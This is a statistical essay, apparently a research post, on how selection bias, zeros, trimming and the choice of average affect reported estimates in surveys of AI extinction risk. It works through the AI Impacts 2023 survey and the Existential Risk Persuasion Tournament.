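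Statisticians call this kind of reweighting exponential tilting. *Modeling Multivariate Missingness with Tree Graphs and Conjugate Odds* (2026) uses it to adapt the distribution of complete answers to people whose answers are partly missing, and notes that tilting keeps many standard distributions within their own family. The normal distribution is one of them. Write x for a person's log-odds. The bell curve is proportional to exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²), and multiplying it by exp(λx) and completing the square gives:

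−(x − μ)²/2σ² + λx = −(x − μ − λσ²)²/2σ² + a constant

The result is another bell curve with the same standard deviation, σ, and its centre moved up by λσ². This kind of selection changes the distribution as if every person had raised their log-odds by λσ².

In the running example σ² is 5.76, so λ = 0.1 moves the centre by 0.576 in log-odds. If the sample's median is 5% (−2.944), the population's median and log-odds average are both 2.9% (−3.520). The mean is 16.1% in the sample and 11.9% in the population.

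| Strength of selection, λ (own calculation) | Inclusion when odds are ten times as high | Population median behind an observed 5% | Population mean behind an observed 16.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ×1 | 5.0% | 16.1% |
| 0.05 | ×1.12 | 3.8% | 13.9% |
| 0.1 | ×1.26 | 2.9% | 11.9% |
| 0.2 | ×1.58 | 1.6% | 8.5% |

A λ of 0.1 is not an extreme assumption, since it makes someone who puts the catastrophe at 50% about 1.6 times as likely to be in the sample as someone who puts it at 1%. In the swimming pool example, the chance of inclusion was proportional to the number of visits. If it were proportional to the odds of catastrophe here, λ would be 1, and a sample median of 5% would correspond to a population median of about 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000 (own calculation). This result is also a reason for caution about the model, because a chance of inclusion cannot exceed 100% and so cannot keep rising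 with the odds.

Under graded selection, which average looks worse again depends on whether the error is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. With λ = 0.1, the sample's median is 1.7 times the population's and its mean is 1.4 times the population's, but the mean is 4.2 percentage points too high and the median only 2.1. A small rise in log-odds increases a probability p by p(1 − p) times that rise, so it adds most near 50% and little near 0% or 100%. The mean includes the large gains of people near 50%, while the median reflects only the gain near 5%.

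In this model, the answers alone cannot reveal λ. A population with a median of 2.9% and λ = 0.1 produces exactly the same distribution of answers as an unselected population with a median of 5%, so collecting more answers would not distinguish them. *Estimation with missing not at random binary outcomes via exponential tilts* (2025) reports a 2016 argument that, in a related model, the observed data have more than one explanation when the strength of selection is unknown.

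Researchers can try several values and see how far the result moves. *Handling Nonmonotone Missing Data with Available Complete-Case Missing Value Assumption* (2022) proposes this kind of sensitivity analysis, and suggests judging which values are plausible by comparing them with the measured effect of an observed variable. For example, the organizers of an AI survey might know each invited person's citation count and could work out how strongly it predicts a response. They would still have to judge whether worry has a weaker or a stronger effect than citations do.

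### What one respondent can do

Selection changes an average by adding or removing respondents. An influence function describes how strongly one respondent affects the average, depending on the estimate they give. Adding a respondent to a survey of n people moves the average by roughly the influence of their estimate divided by n + 1. Removing someone who gave that estimate moves it by about the same amount in the opposite direction.

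An answer's influence on the mean is its distance from the current mean. The log-odds average works the same way on the log-odds scale. *Estimates Viewed as Functionals*, a set of course notes, derives the median's influence as 1/(2h) for every answer above the median and −1/(2h) for every answer below it, where h is the density at the median. The table shows the results of applying these rules when a thousandth person joins a sample of 999 whose answers follow the running example.

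| Estimate of the added person (own calculation) | Change in arithmetic mean, points | Change in median, points | Change in log-odds average, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | −0.016 | −0.014 | −0.084 |
| 0.01% | −0.016 | −0.014 | −0.030 |
| 1% | −0.015 | −0.014 | −0.008 |
| 20% | +0.004 | +0.014 | +0.007 |
| 90% | +0.074 | +0.014 | +0.024 |

As with the five estimates, answers of 1% and one in a billion move the mean almost equally far, but the lower answer moves the log-odds average about ten times as far as the higher one. *Estimates Viewed as Functionals* also describes the gross-error sensitivity, which is the largest influence any answer can have. In the running example, before division by n + 1, it is about 84 points for the mean, 14 for the median and infinite for the log-odds average.

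This differs from the usual lesson in statistics courses, where the mean is the standard example of unbounded influence. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that a bounded influence function suggests that small contamination does little harm, while an unbounded one is a sign of sensitivity to extreme observations. Incomes have no upper limit, so a single billionaire can move their mean a long way. Probabilities stop at 0% and 100%, which limits how far an extreme answer can move their mean, but converting them to log-odds removes both limits.

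Small influences add up when the missing people resemble one another. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, estimate how far a result could move if a small share of the data were missing, by adding the influences of the observations that matter most. They point out that people who refuse to answer cannot safely be treated as a random subset. In the economics papers they tested, removing less than 1% of the sample could overturn several results. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing one observation out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated average effect on household profit, a sensitivity that the standard errors did not reveal.

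Summing the influences of the top 1% of estimates in the running example gives falls of about 0.8 points in the mean, 0.3 points in the log-odds average and 0.14 points in the median (own calculation). The fall in the mean matches the exact calculation. Relative to their starting values, the log-odds average falls by about 6%, the mean by 5% and the median by 3%.

Adding up respondents' influences is reliable only when a small share of them drop out, because each departure changes the average and the density used to calculate the next respondent's influence. Broderick and colleagues recommend checking the result by rerunning the analysis without the influential observations. When the lowest half of respondents in the running example drop out, adding their influences predicts a 7.1-point rise in the median, but the actual rise is 16.0 points (own calculation).

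## What do zeros and extremely small estimates do to each average?

A very low answer can pull the log-odds average down without limit, so it matters how low people's answers go. Many surveys reveal little about this because people round to whole percentages. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is more informative because many participants gave estimates far below 1%.

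### Who took part and how they answered

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports that 169 people took part in the tournament. Williams, writing with FRI, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war. Some of FRI's other posts swap the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI extinction by 2100, so there must have been 89 superforecasters, not 80. Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where extinction from AI is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

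Participants refined their forecasts over four stages, working in teams and writing out their reasons. FRI couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, so it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. It also gave prizes for persuasive reasoning. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that despite these incentives and four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views.

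Estimates varied even more within each group than between groups. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest non-zero one. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty, but two gave answers several powers of ten lower. The answers of the 15 experts on existential risk in general were closer together but still differed by a factor of ten to a hundred.

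Across all groups, 163 people answered this question, and seven of them, including six superforecasters, said exactly zero. The middle 90% of the non-zero answers ran from about one in a million to 37%, with a median of 1.0%.

Unlike the answers in the running example, these are skewed toward low values in log-odds. The lowest odds in that range are about 1/10,000 of the median odds, while the highest are only about 60 times the median. The long lower tail pulls the log-odds average of the non-zero answers down to about 0.4%, less than half their median (own calculation from published annual rates).

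### One zero, or several very small answers

If one person answers zero, the product of everyone's odds is zero, and so is the log-odds average, even if the other 162 people all answer 50%. An answer of 100% makes the average 100%, because its odds are infinite. If one person answers 0% and another answers 100%, the average is undefined.

Replacing a tiny estimate with zero barely changes the mean or the median, although the median becomes zero if about half the group answers zero.

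Tiny answers above zero don't make the log-odds average collapse, but they still move it. If k people out of n each lower their odds by m powers of ten, the pooled odds fall by a factor of:

10^(km/n)

Suppose one of 88 people changes their answer from one in a million to one in a quadrillion, nine powers of ten lower. This divides the pooled odds by 10^(9/88), or 1.27, so a log-odds average that started at 1% would fall to 0.79%. If seven people make the same change, the factor is 10^(63/88), or 5.2, and the average would fall from 1% to 0.19%. In both cases, the median would stay the same and the mean would fall by less than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point (own calculation).

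One person making this change would divide the pooled odds by 4 in a group of 15, but by only 1.016 in a survey of 1,321 people.

If one respondent's estimate drops from one in a million to one in a quadrillion, the average log-odds falls by as much as it would rise if that estimate went from one in a million to 99.9%. The first change would hardly matter in practice, since both answers mean that the person expects no catastrophe, while the second would turn a firm sceptic into someone who is nearly certain of one.

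### Dropping zeros or replacing them

Taking a log-odds average of answers that include zeros requires changing the data first. The simplest way is to leave the zeros out. One reason to do so is that a probability of zero is hard to defend. New evidence multiplies a person's odds, so someone who really meant zero could never change their mind. Most people who answer zero probably mean that the risk is too small to bother with.

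Zeros are better counted among the lowest estimates than dropped. Dropping them truncates the sample from below, as happens when a survey fails to reach the most sceptical people. Leaving out the seven zeros raises the mean of the 163 answers by 4.5% of its value and moves the median up three and a half places in the order. Among the superforecasters, leaving out the zeros removes almost 7% of the group.

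Another option is to replace each zero with a small positive number, called a floor. This keeps the sceptics in the sample, but someone has to choose the floor. The table shows how much that choice changes the log-odds average of the 163 answers.

| Treatment of the seven zeros (own calculation, approximate) | Log-odds average | Pooled odds, compared with dropping the zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.4% | the same |
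| Replace with the 5th percentile of the other answers, about one in a million | 0.3% | divided by 1.44 |
| Replace with the lowest other answer, about one in 100 billion | 0.2% | divided by 2.35 |
| Replace with one in a quadrillion | 0.1% | divided by 3.49 |
| Leave them at zero | 0% | zero |

None of the floors would visibly change the mean or the median. For the log-odds average, the analyst's choice of floor determines how strongly 4% of the participants disagree with the rest, and those participants gave no number that could show which floor is right.

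*Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts* (Hickman and Jacobs, 2023), the manual for code published by FRI, describes a log-odds average that replaces each zero with the 5th percentile of the non-zero forecasts, and each 100% with the matching high percentile. If every forecast is zero, the program uses a probability of one in 100 trillion. An advantage of using the 5th percentile is that it comes from the group's own answers, but this also means that the value replacing each zero depends on who else took part. If more sceptics with tiny non-zero estimates had joined, that value would have been lower.

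The rule changes only the zeros, so it leaves alone the non-zero answers below one in a million, which about eight people gave in the tournament. Oddly, someone who answered one in 100 billion therefore pulls the average down further than someone who answered zero. Replacing the one-in-100-billion answer with zero would raise the pooled odds by about 7% (own calculation).

Winsorizing avoids this reversal. It raises every answer below a chosen percentile to that percentile, and usually lowers the highest answers in the same way. Winsorizing the running example at the 5th and 95th percentiles leaves the median and the log-odds average at 5%, because the changes at the two ends cancel. The mean falls from 16.1% to 15.5%, almost entirely because every answer above 73% now counts as 73%.

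If an analyst winsorizes only the lowest twentieth of estimates in the running example, the log-odds average rises from 5.0% to 5.2%. Removing the same people raises it to 6.4% (own calculation). Winsorizing has a smaller effect because it keeps the sceptics in the sample with less extreme estimates. It is still a kind of selection, since the analyst treats differences below the cut-off as uninformative.

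### Trimming

Trimming removes the lowest and highest answers altogether. Trimming a tenth from each end of the 163 tournament answers would remove the seven zeros, the next nine lowest answers and the 16 highest. In small panels, trimming can remove a large share of the opinions. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, once dropped the highest and lowest of seven forecasts, two sevenths of the panel, before taking a geometric mean of the rest.

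Hickman and Jacobs' package includes three kinds of trimmed mean, which exclude different respondents from the same data. One drops the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of the forecasts. Another finds the shortest interval that contains 90% of the forecasts and averages the forecasts inside it. When most estimates are close to zero, that interval starts near zero and leaves out the high estimates.

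The third, called softening the mean, trims only one side. It removes the highest tenth of the estimates if the mean is above 0.5 and the lowest tenth if it is below. The source file, *R/agg.R*, expects forecasts on a scale from 0 to 100, so the threshold is half a percent, and a group with a mean of 16% loses its highest estimates. If the threshold were 50%, the group would lose its lowest estimates instead, which would pull the mean towards the middle.

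| Rule, applied to the running example (own calculation) | Who is removed | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| No trimming | Nobody | 16.1% |
| Trim a tenth from each end | Lowest and highest tenth | 10.8% |
| Shortest interval with 90% of the forecasts | Highest tenth | 9.7% |
| Softened mean, threshold at 50% | Lowest tenth | 17.9% |
| Softened mean, threshold at 0.5% as in the code | Highest tenth | 9.7% |

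The highest result is nearly twice the lowest, although the respondents' opinions are the same in every row. A reader who sees only the phrase "trimmed mean" can't tell which of these figures it refers to. An analyst who trims should at least report how many answers they removed from each end, along with the untrimmed average.

### How the question format creates or removes tiny answers

FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and US. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

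In a follow-up survey, FRI asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1-in-X". It first showed them ten known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI extinction to 1 in 30 million. The original medians were 750,000 and 600,000 times as high (own calculation).

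A few extreme answers barely change the median, but the new format changed the answers of at least a large part of the group, so the median fell. The mean might have fallen much less. If just one respondent in 20 had still said 50%, the mean would have been at least 2.5%.

The follow-up changed two things, so it doesn't show whether the odds format or the examples lowered the answers. FRI could separate the two effects by showing one group the same rare events as percentages, and asking another group for odds after showing it only common events. It's also unclear which set of answers is closer to what people believe, because percentages suggest numbers between 1 and 99, while a list of very rare events suggests very small probabilities.

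The experiment tested only the public. Experts who already had a figure in mind may be harder to influence, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even if the factor for these groups were a thousandth of the one seen among the public, their answers would be several hundred times lower. The tournament's materials may have raised answers, because they listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5% and the lowest 0.05%. Many superforecasters still gave estimates far below 0.05%.

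Whole-number answers hide differences among sceptics. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found that its US respondents' most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 1%, although the median was around 15%. Some of the people who answered 1% may have meant one in a hundred, while others may have meant "almost impossible" and chosen the smallest number that seemed available. If zero is the only possible answer below 1%, the log-odds average must be either zero or at least 1%.

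Answer boxes that must add up to 100% make this worse. AI Impacts used such boxes for its question about the long-run effects of advanced AI. With three boxes, someone who gives the worst outcome a one-in-a-million chance might have to enter 50%, 49.9999% and 0.0001%. Many people would round the last number to 0% or 1%, and the log-odds average depends heavily on which they choose.

Suppose 80 people in a group of 100 say 5% and the other 20 believe the chance is one in a million. If the 20 report exactly what they believe, the mean is 4.0%, the median 5% and the log-odds average 0.6%. If the 20 all round up to 1%, the mean rises to 4.2% and the log-odds average to 3.6%. If even one of them rounds down to zero, the log-odds average is zero (own calculation).

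### Do extreme answers carry information?

A tiny estimate may be the result of careful thought. Killing everyone on Earth, including people in remote places, would be very hard. A forecaster might split the catastrophe into six necessary steps, each with a 10% chance given the ones before it, which gives a probability of one in a million. An analyst who discards this estimate because it is extreme removes a reasoned view from the average.

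The tournament gives some reason to take low estimates seriously. Among superforecasters in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring, which tests how well a person predicts other participants' answers, the median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. People who paid little attention would probably not have scored so well, but a high score doesn't mean that someone is right about extinction.

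Some extreme answers seem to have little to do with arguments about AI. Five people, all superforecasters, gave zero for extinction from any cause by 2100. If they were consistent, they also account for most of the seven zeros for AI, and those zeros would then reflect a general belief that humanity can't die out this century. One participant recalled a teammate who said that only God could end the world. Others described careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. These anecdotes don't show that the people who gave tiny estimates were more careless than the rest.

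Even a careful argument supports an estimate near 0% or 100% only if the forecaster is very confident in the argument. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but the forecaster sees a 1% chance that the argument is mistaken and would say 5% if it were. The overall estimate should then be about 1 in 2,000, almost all of it from the chance of a mistake. The same applies to near-certainty of catastrophe. If an argument implies 99.9%, but has a 10% chance of being wrong and the forecaster would fall back on 5%, the estimate should be about 90% (own calculation).

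We can't use track records to determine which extreme estimates to trust. We can test someone's 75% forecasts on a few dozen events, but testing their one-in-a-million forecasts would take millions of events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares participants' forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Members of the public with more accurate near-term forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, but among experts, near-term accuracy had no meaningful relationship with long-term risk estimates.

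More of the tournament's questions will have answers by 2030, and FRI plans to use those answers to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term risks, as it explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Until then, an analyst who removes or raises the lowest estimates relies on a judgement about the people who gave them. Reporting the number of zeros, and the log-odds average under two or three different floors, lets readers see how much the average depends on that judgement.

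## Does a median that stays at 5% show that a survey is free of selection?

AI Impacts treats the median of 5% as the headline result of its 2023 survey. Zeros and tiny estimates hardly affect the median. Some researchers object that the people who answered may have been more worried than the rest of the field. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in October 2025, and several of her arguments rest on the median staying at 5% when she leaves people out or assumes the worst about missing answers.

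### The objection

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints from researchers whom AI Impacts had invited to take its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't respond because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email, and people eager to be heard.

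A refusal like Dietterich's can bias the result directly, because it depends on what a person thinks about the subject. One like Mitchell's can bias it only if busy people hold different views from people with time to spare. Some critics of the questions did take part, including Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, who later regretted it.

A comment in an online discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors six parts in pictures*, gives a hypothetical example of how selection could inflate the share of concerned researchers. If 40% of respondents give catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and researchers who are that concerned are three times as likely to answer as the others, the share in the whole field would be about 18% (own calculation), which the comment rounds to 20%.

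### The reply

AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 authors, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and at least four reminders followed.

Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that most people could not have chosen whether to take part based on their views on extinction, because they didn't know the survey would ask about it. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to respond, but thinks there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

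Suppose this last group gave catastrophe an average chance of 30%, nearly twice the survey's mean of 16.2%. The other respondents would then have a mean of 14.6%. If the group were three times as common among respondents as it should be, correcting for that would lower the survey's mean by only about one point, to 15.2% (own calculation). A small group of committed activists can't account for most of the result unless its estimates are much higher than 30%.

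AI Impacts also defends the response rate as typical, citing a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys with a median rate of 26% and an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But a typical response rate doesn't make the answers representative, because other surveys with low response rates have the same problem.

### What the dropout check establishes

Grace's worst-case check concerns people who started the survey but left before the end or skipped a question. The survey asked about extinction-level outcomes in two places. For the first, she assumes that the missing 5% of starters were the least concerned. For the second, she assumes that another 5%, also the least concerned, skipped the question. The true medians would then be the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the answers received, which are both still 5%.

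A general rule gives the same figures. Let f be the share of people who answered. If everyone missing would have given a lower estimate than everyone present, the true median is at this position among the answers:

1 − 1/(2f)

Suppose a share f of the group remains. If everyone missing would have given a higher estimate, the full group's median is at position 1/(2f) among the remaining answers, counted from the lowest. If everyone missing would have given a lower estimate, it is at 1 − 1/(2f). This lower position is 47.4% when f is 0.95, and 44.6% after two losses of 5%, when f is 0.9025 (own calculation). The check is sound, and it bounds how far dropout could have moved the median without assuming why people left.

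A median that stays at 5% is less reassuring if we include people who opened the survey but answered nothing. Grace and colleagues count 492 of them, out of 3,270 who opened it. This group would include anyone who read the opening questions and then refused to answer. The question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, with its "extremely bad" outcome, received 2,704 answers, so 17% of those who opened the survey did not answer it. If all of them were less concerned than every respondent, the median for everyone who opened the survey would be at the 39.5th percentile of the respondents' answers. Since 42.2% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome less than 5%, that median would be below 5% (own calculation).

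This case is deliberately extreme. People could see only three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction. AI Impacts reasonably thinks many of the 492 left before reaching it.

The dropout argument is also weaker for the previous survey, in 2022, which only 73% of respondents finished. For a question at the end, the same worst case puts the true median at the 31st percentile of the answers (own calculation).

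### The 85% who never took part

With f = 0.15, the rule gives positions of −233% and 333%, which don't exist. The rule limits the median only when more than half the people answer, so here the median could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Economists often call these limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski.

The limits for the mean, calculated earlier, are 2.4% and about 87%. The log-odds average has no useful limits at any response rate below 100%, since a single missing answer of 0% or 100% would determine it.

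In the survey, 47% of respondents gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Even in the worst case, where nobody else agreed with them, they would be 7% of everyone contacted, or about 1,300 researchers (own calculation, applying the share to all respondents because AI Impacts assigned the question at random). Selection can't lower this minimum, so the survey refutes the claim that almost nobody in the field takes the risk seriously. AI Impacts gives this as one of the main reasons for running the survey.

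The response rate would have to be about 87% to guarantee that the median among everyone contacted was at least 5%. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 57.8% of respondents gave 5% or more. If all the missing people had given less, those respondents would need to make up at least half of everyone contacted to keep the median from falling below 5%, which requires a response rate of 0.5/0.578, or 87%. Few voluntary surveys of busy professionals reach that rate.

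Another large survey doesn't supply the missing answers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether public debate reflects their opinions. AI Impacts, which runs the competing survey, puts this survey's response rate at 4%. If that figure is right, the views of the other 96% of people contacted would be unknown even if every respondent agreed.

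A survey's result also depends on the question asked. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3% of researchers surveyed were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. A researcher could give that outcome a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, so the 3% neither confirms nor contradicts the 5% median.

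### How a pile of answers holds the median in place

Worst cases are unlikely, so it is more useful to ask how much respondents and non-respondents would have to differ to change the median. The difference may be surprisingly large because answers heap at round numbers. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 42.2% of respondents gave less than 5%, about 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave 10% or more. Most of the middle group presumably answered exactly 5%, and the median stays at 5% as long as the middle answer is one of those.

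Suppose that of 100 respondents, 42 say 1%, 20 say 5%, 28 say 10% and 10 say 40%. Suppose also that people who would say 40% were four times as likely to respond as everyone else. The table compares the respondents' answers with those of the population they came from.

| Ten most worried were four times as likely to respond (own calculation) | Respondents | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8.2% | 5.6% |
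| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Log-odds average | 4.0% | 3.2% |

The selection is strong, and the respondents' mean is nearly 50% higher than the population's. The median is the same in both groups, so an analyst who looked only at the median would conclude that the survey was free of selection.

The cluster of answers at 5% keeps the median there only if selection is limited. In the real answers, 57.8% of people gave 5% or more and 42.2% gave less, a ratio of 1.37. If the first group were more than 1.37 times as likely to respond as the second, they would be a minority of the field, and the field's median would be below 5%. It might then drop to the next common answer, such as 2% or 1%, while the mean would fall only from 9.0% to about 8%. For the field's median to rise to 10%, people below 10% would have to be 1.63 times as likely to respond as people at 10% or more (own calculation).

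The threefold difference in the online comment is therefore more than enough to bring this median below 5%. Even a difference that would be hard to notice would be enough. If 52% of the people who didn't take part would have said less than 5%, compared with 42% of those who did, the median of everyone contacted would be below 5% (own calculation).

### People who had thought little about the subject

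Grace's strongest argument uses respondents who had given the subject "very little" or "a little" thought, meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Such people probably didn't take a 15-minute survey out of worry about AI. Yet their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. AI Impacts concludes that highly concerned people aren't the reason the median is at least 5%.

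This argument is right as far as it goes. If prior interest in AI risk had produced the headline median, removing the interested people should have lowered it. But selection can also act within the group that has thought little about the question. In the logit-normal model, suppose that at every level of prior thought the true median is 1% and the chance of responding rises equally steeply with the estimate. Both groups' medians would then rise to 5%, and comparing them would not reveal the selection. The argument therefore also has to assume that, among people who have barely considered the question, the chance of responding doesn't depend on the estimate they would give. The vague invitation makes this assumption plausible, but it can't be tested by comparing the medians.

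Means would be a better comparison, because they can change even when many respondents answer 5%. Grace and colleagues report medians (5% and 9% on the extinction question) and shares by amount of thought, but not means.

The figures for the question about extremely bad outcomes contradict each other. In one table, 34% of the 621 people who had thought little put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 71% of the 1,113 who had thought a lot. Another table gives a median of 5% for both groups. If 71% of a group answers above 10%, its median must be above 10%.

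The 71% also conflicts with the survey's total. If it were right, the two groups in the first table would together include about 1,000 people above 10%, but only about 1,030 people in the whole sample gave 10% or more. That would leave about 30 of the roughly 970 people who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought, or 3% (own calculation), which is hard to believe when the share is above 30% in both neighbouring groups. The first table probably contains an error, and neither side should rely on it. The anonymized answers are public, so anyone could calculate the correct shares and the missing means.

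AI Impacts also points out that the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, when the response rate was somewhat higher. But similar selection in each survey would also produce a stable median. Grace and colleagues mention a 2019 survey by another team that offered the same five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, to people who had published at two of the same conferences. About 20% of those contacted took part, and their median for the extremely bad outcome was 2%. Opinion may have differed that year, but 2% is one of the answers we might expect if the median fell just below the cluster of answers at 5%.

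### What is known about the non-respondents

Grace and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents by looking up public information on random samples of 369 and 589 people. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

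These differences don't all shift the estimates in the same direction. Respondents from industry and academia had the same median on the extinction question. The median was 10% for respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia and 5% for those with degrees from Europe and North America, so including more Asian-educated respondents would raise the estimates.

The citation figures support Mitchell's suspicion that senior people respond less, but not the idea that this inflates the result. Of respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59.0% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, slightly above the 57.8% for everyone. But among people with 20 or more years in their current field, the share was 48.0%. The authors describe the effect of seniority as small, and in percentage points it is, but it is enough to put this group's median below 5%.

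Demographic checks like these can't detect selection on opinion. Two researchers of the same age, employer and country may differ in whether they respond because one finds the subject absorbing and the other finds it silly.

In 2024, AI Impacts tried to ask about this directly by including a link where people could explain why they didn't want to take the survey. Only 12 people replied, out of tens of thousands. Two of them said that one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. AI Impacts thinks this suggests that opinion might explain around 10% of refusals, though it doubts the share is that high.

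The median would stay at 5% if 10% of non-respondents had refused for this reason and would all have put the probability of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, while the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. It would fall below 5% if that share were above 16%. Two out of 12 is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 48% (own calculation). That interval assumes that the 12 were typical, but people with a strong reason for refusing are probably more likely to explain it.

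### How strong would selection have to be?

We can use the graded-selection model to calculate how strongly worry must affect the chance of responding for a given true median to appear as 5%. If the true median is 1%, selection has to raise the median log-odds from −4.595 to −2.944, a rise of 1.651. Dividing this by the running example's variance, 5.76, gives λ = 0.287. A person whose estimate has ten times the odds of another's must therefore be 10^0.287, or about 1.9, times as likely to respond.

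| True median behind an observed 5% (own calculation) | Response when odds are ten times as high | Response at 50% compared with 1% | True mean behind an observed 16.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | ×1.2 | ×1.5 | 12.2% |
| 2% | ×1.5 | ×2.1 | 9.6% |
| 1% | ×1.9 | ×3.7 | 6.2% |
| 0.5% | ×2.6 | ×6.5 | 3.9% |

If the true median is 1% and the overall response rate is 15%, these ratios imply that about 3% of the people who put the risk at 0.01% would respond. The response rate would be 12% among people who put it at 1%, 24% at 10%, 44% at 50% and 83% at 90% (own calculation).

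Nearly all of that difference would have to arise before people saw any questions, because 82% of those contacted never opened the survey. They had only the emails to judge by, though some may have recognized Grace or AI Impacts, or followed the links to earlier surveys. AI Impacts tried different affiliations and logos in 2022 and found no systematic effect on the response rate, but it warns that this wasn't a careful experiment. More simply, "the future of AI progress" may appeal to people who already think about that future and are more worried on average.

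A true median of 1% seems unlikely, because it is hard to see how such an email could attract 44% of one group and 12% of the other. A true median of 3% is much more plausible, because it requires people who estimate 50% to be only 1.5 times as likely to respond as people who estimate 1%. That is no larger than the differences the survey team found for industry researchers and for women. The published checks do not rule out a difference of this size. However, the answers in the running example do not heap on particular values, so in the real survey the same selection might leave the median at 5% or move it directly to 2%.

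### What a follow-up could settle

Grace acknowledges that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect. The online critic similarly proposed inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 people and offering each about $100. A smaller survey would have a larger sampling error, but the 2023 survey's was so small that there is room to trade some precision for less bias.

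A follow-up of non-respondents could be smaller still. The organizers would try to reach a random sample of them by phone, through colleagues or with higher payments, and ask only one or two questions. About 200 answers would usually be enough to tell whether the share of non-respondents with estimates below 5% is 42%, as among respondents, or 52%, which would bring the overall median below 5% (own calculation, with 80% power at the 5% significance level).

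The follow-up also needs a high response rate. If 70% of the sampled non-respondents answered, they would represent about 60% of everyone originally contacted, leaving roughly a quarter unknown. The worst-case range for the mean would shrink from 85 points to about 26. The median, which previously had no worst-case limits, would have them at about the 33rd and 67th percentiles of the combined answers. If fewer than 41% answered, the median would still have no such limits (own calculation, ignoring sampling error).

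The existing data might help detect selection. Before the main survey in 2023, Grace and colleagues offered payment to one random group of about 1,000 people and none to another, and the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. If payment brought in people who cared less about the subject, the paid group should have given lower estimates. The comparison would be imperfect because the team later offered payment to the unpaid group too. The team could also compare people who answered the first invitation with those who answered only after several reminders. If estimates fall with each reminder, the people who never answered are probably even less worried.

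## How does the choice of average change comparisons between surveys?

In February 2026, people attending a meeting on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) gave estimates with a median of 25%, five times the 5% median of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The attendees' mean was 34%, only about twice the researchers' mean.

### The surveys

The meeting was the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders of the field. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to let the organizers publish their answers.

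Two surveys from 2021 covered people who study the long-term effects of AI. Rob Bensinger ran the first while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He sent it to MIRI and several other organizations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 people answered. Clarke and colleagues sent the second to a wider range of institutes and some independent researchers, and received 75 answers.

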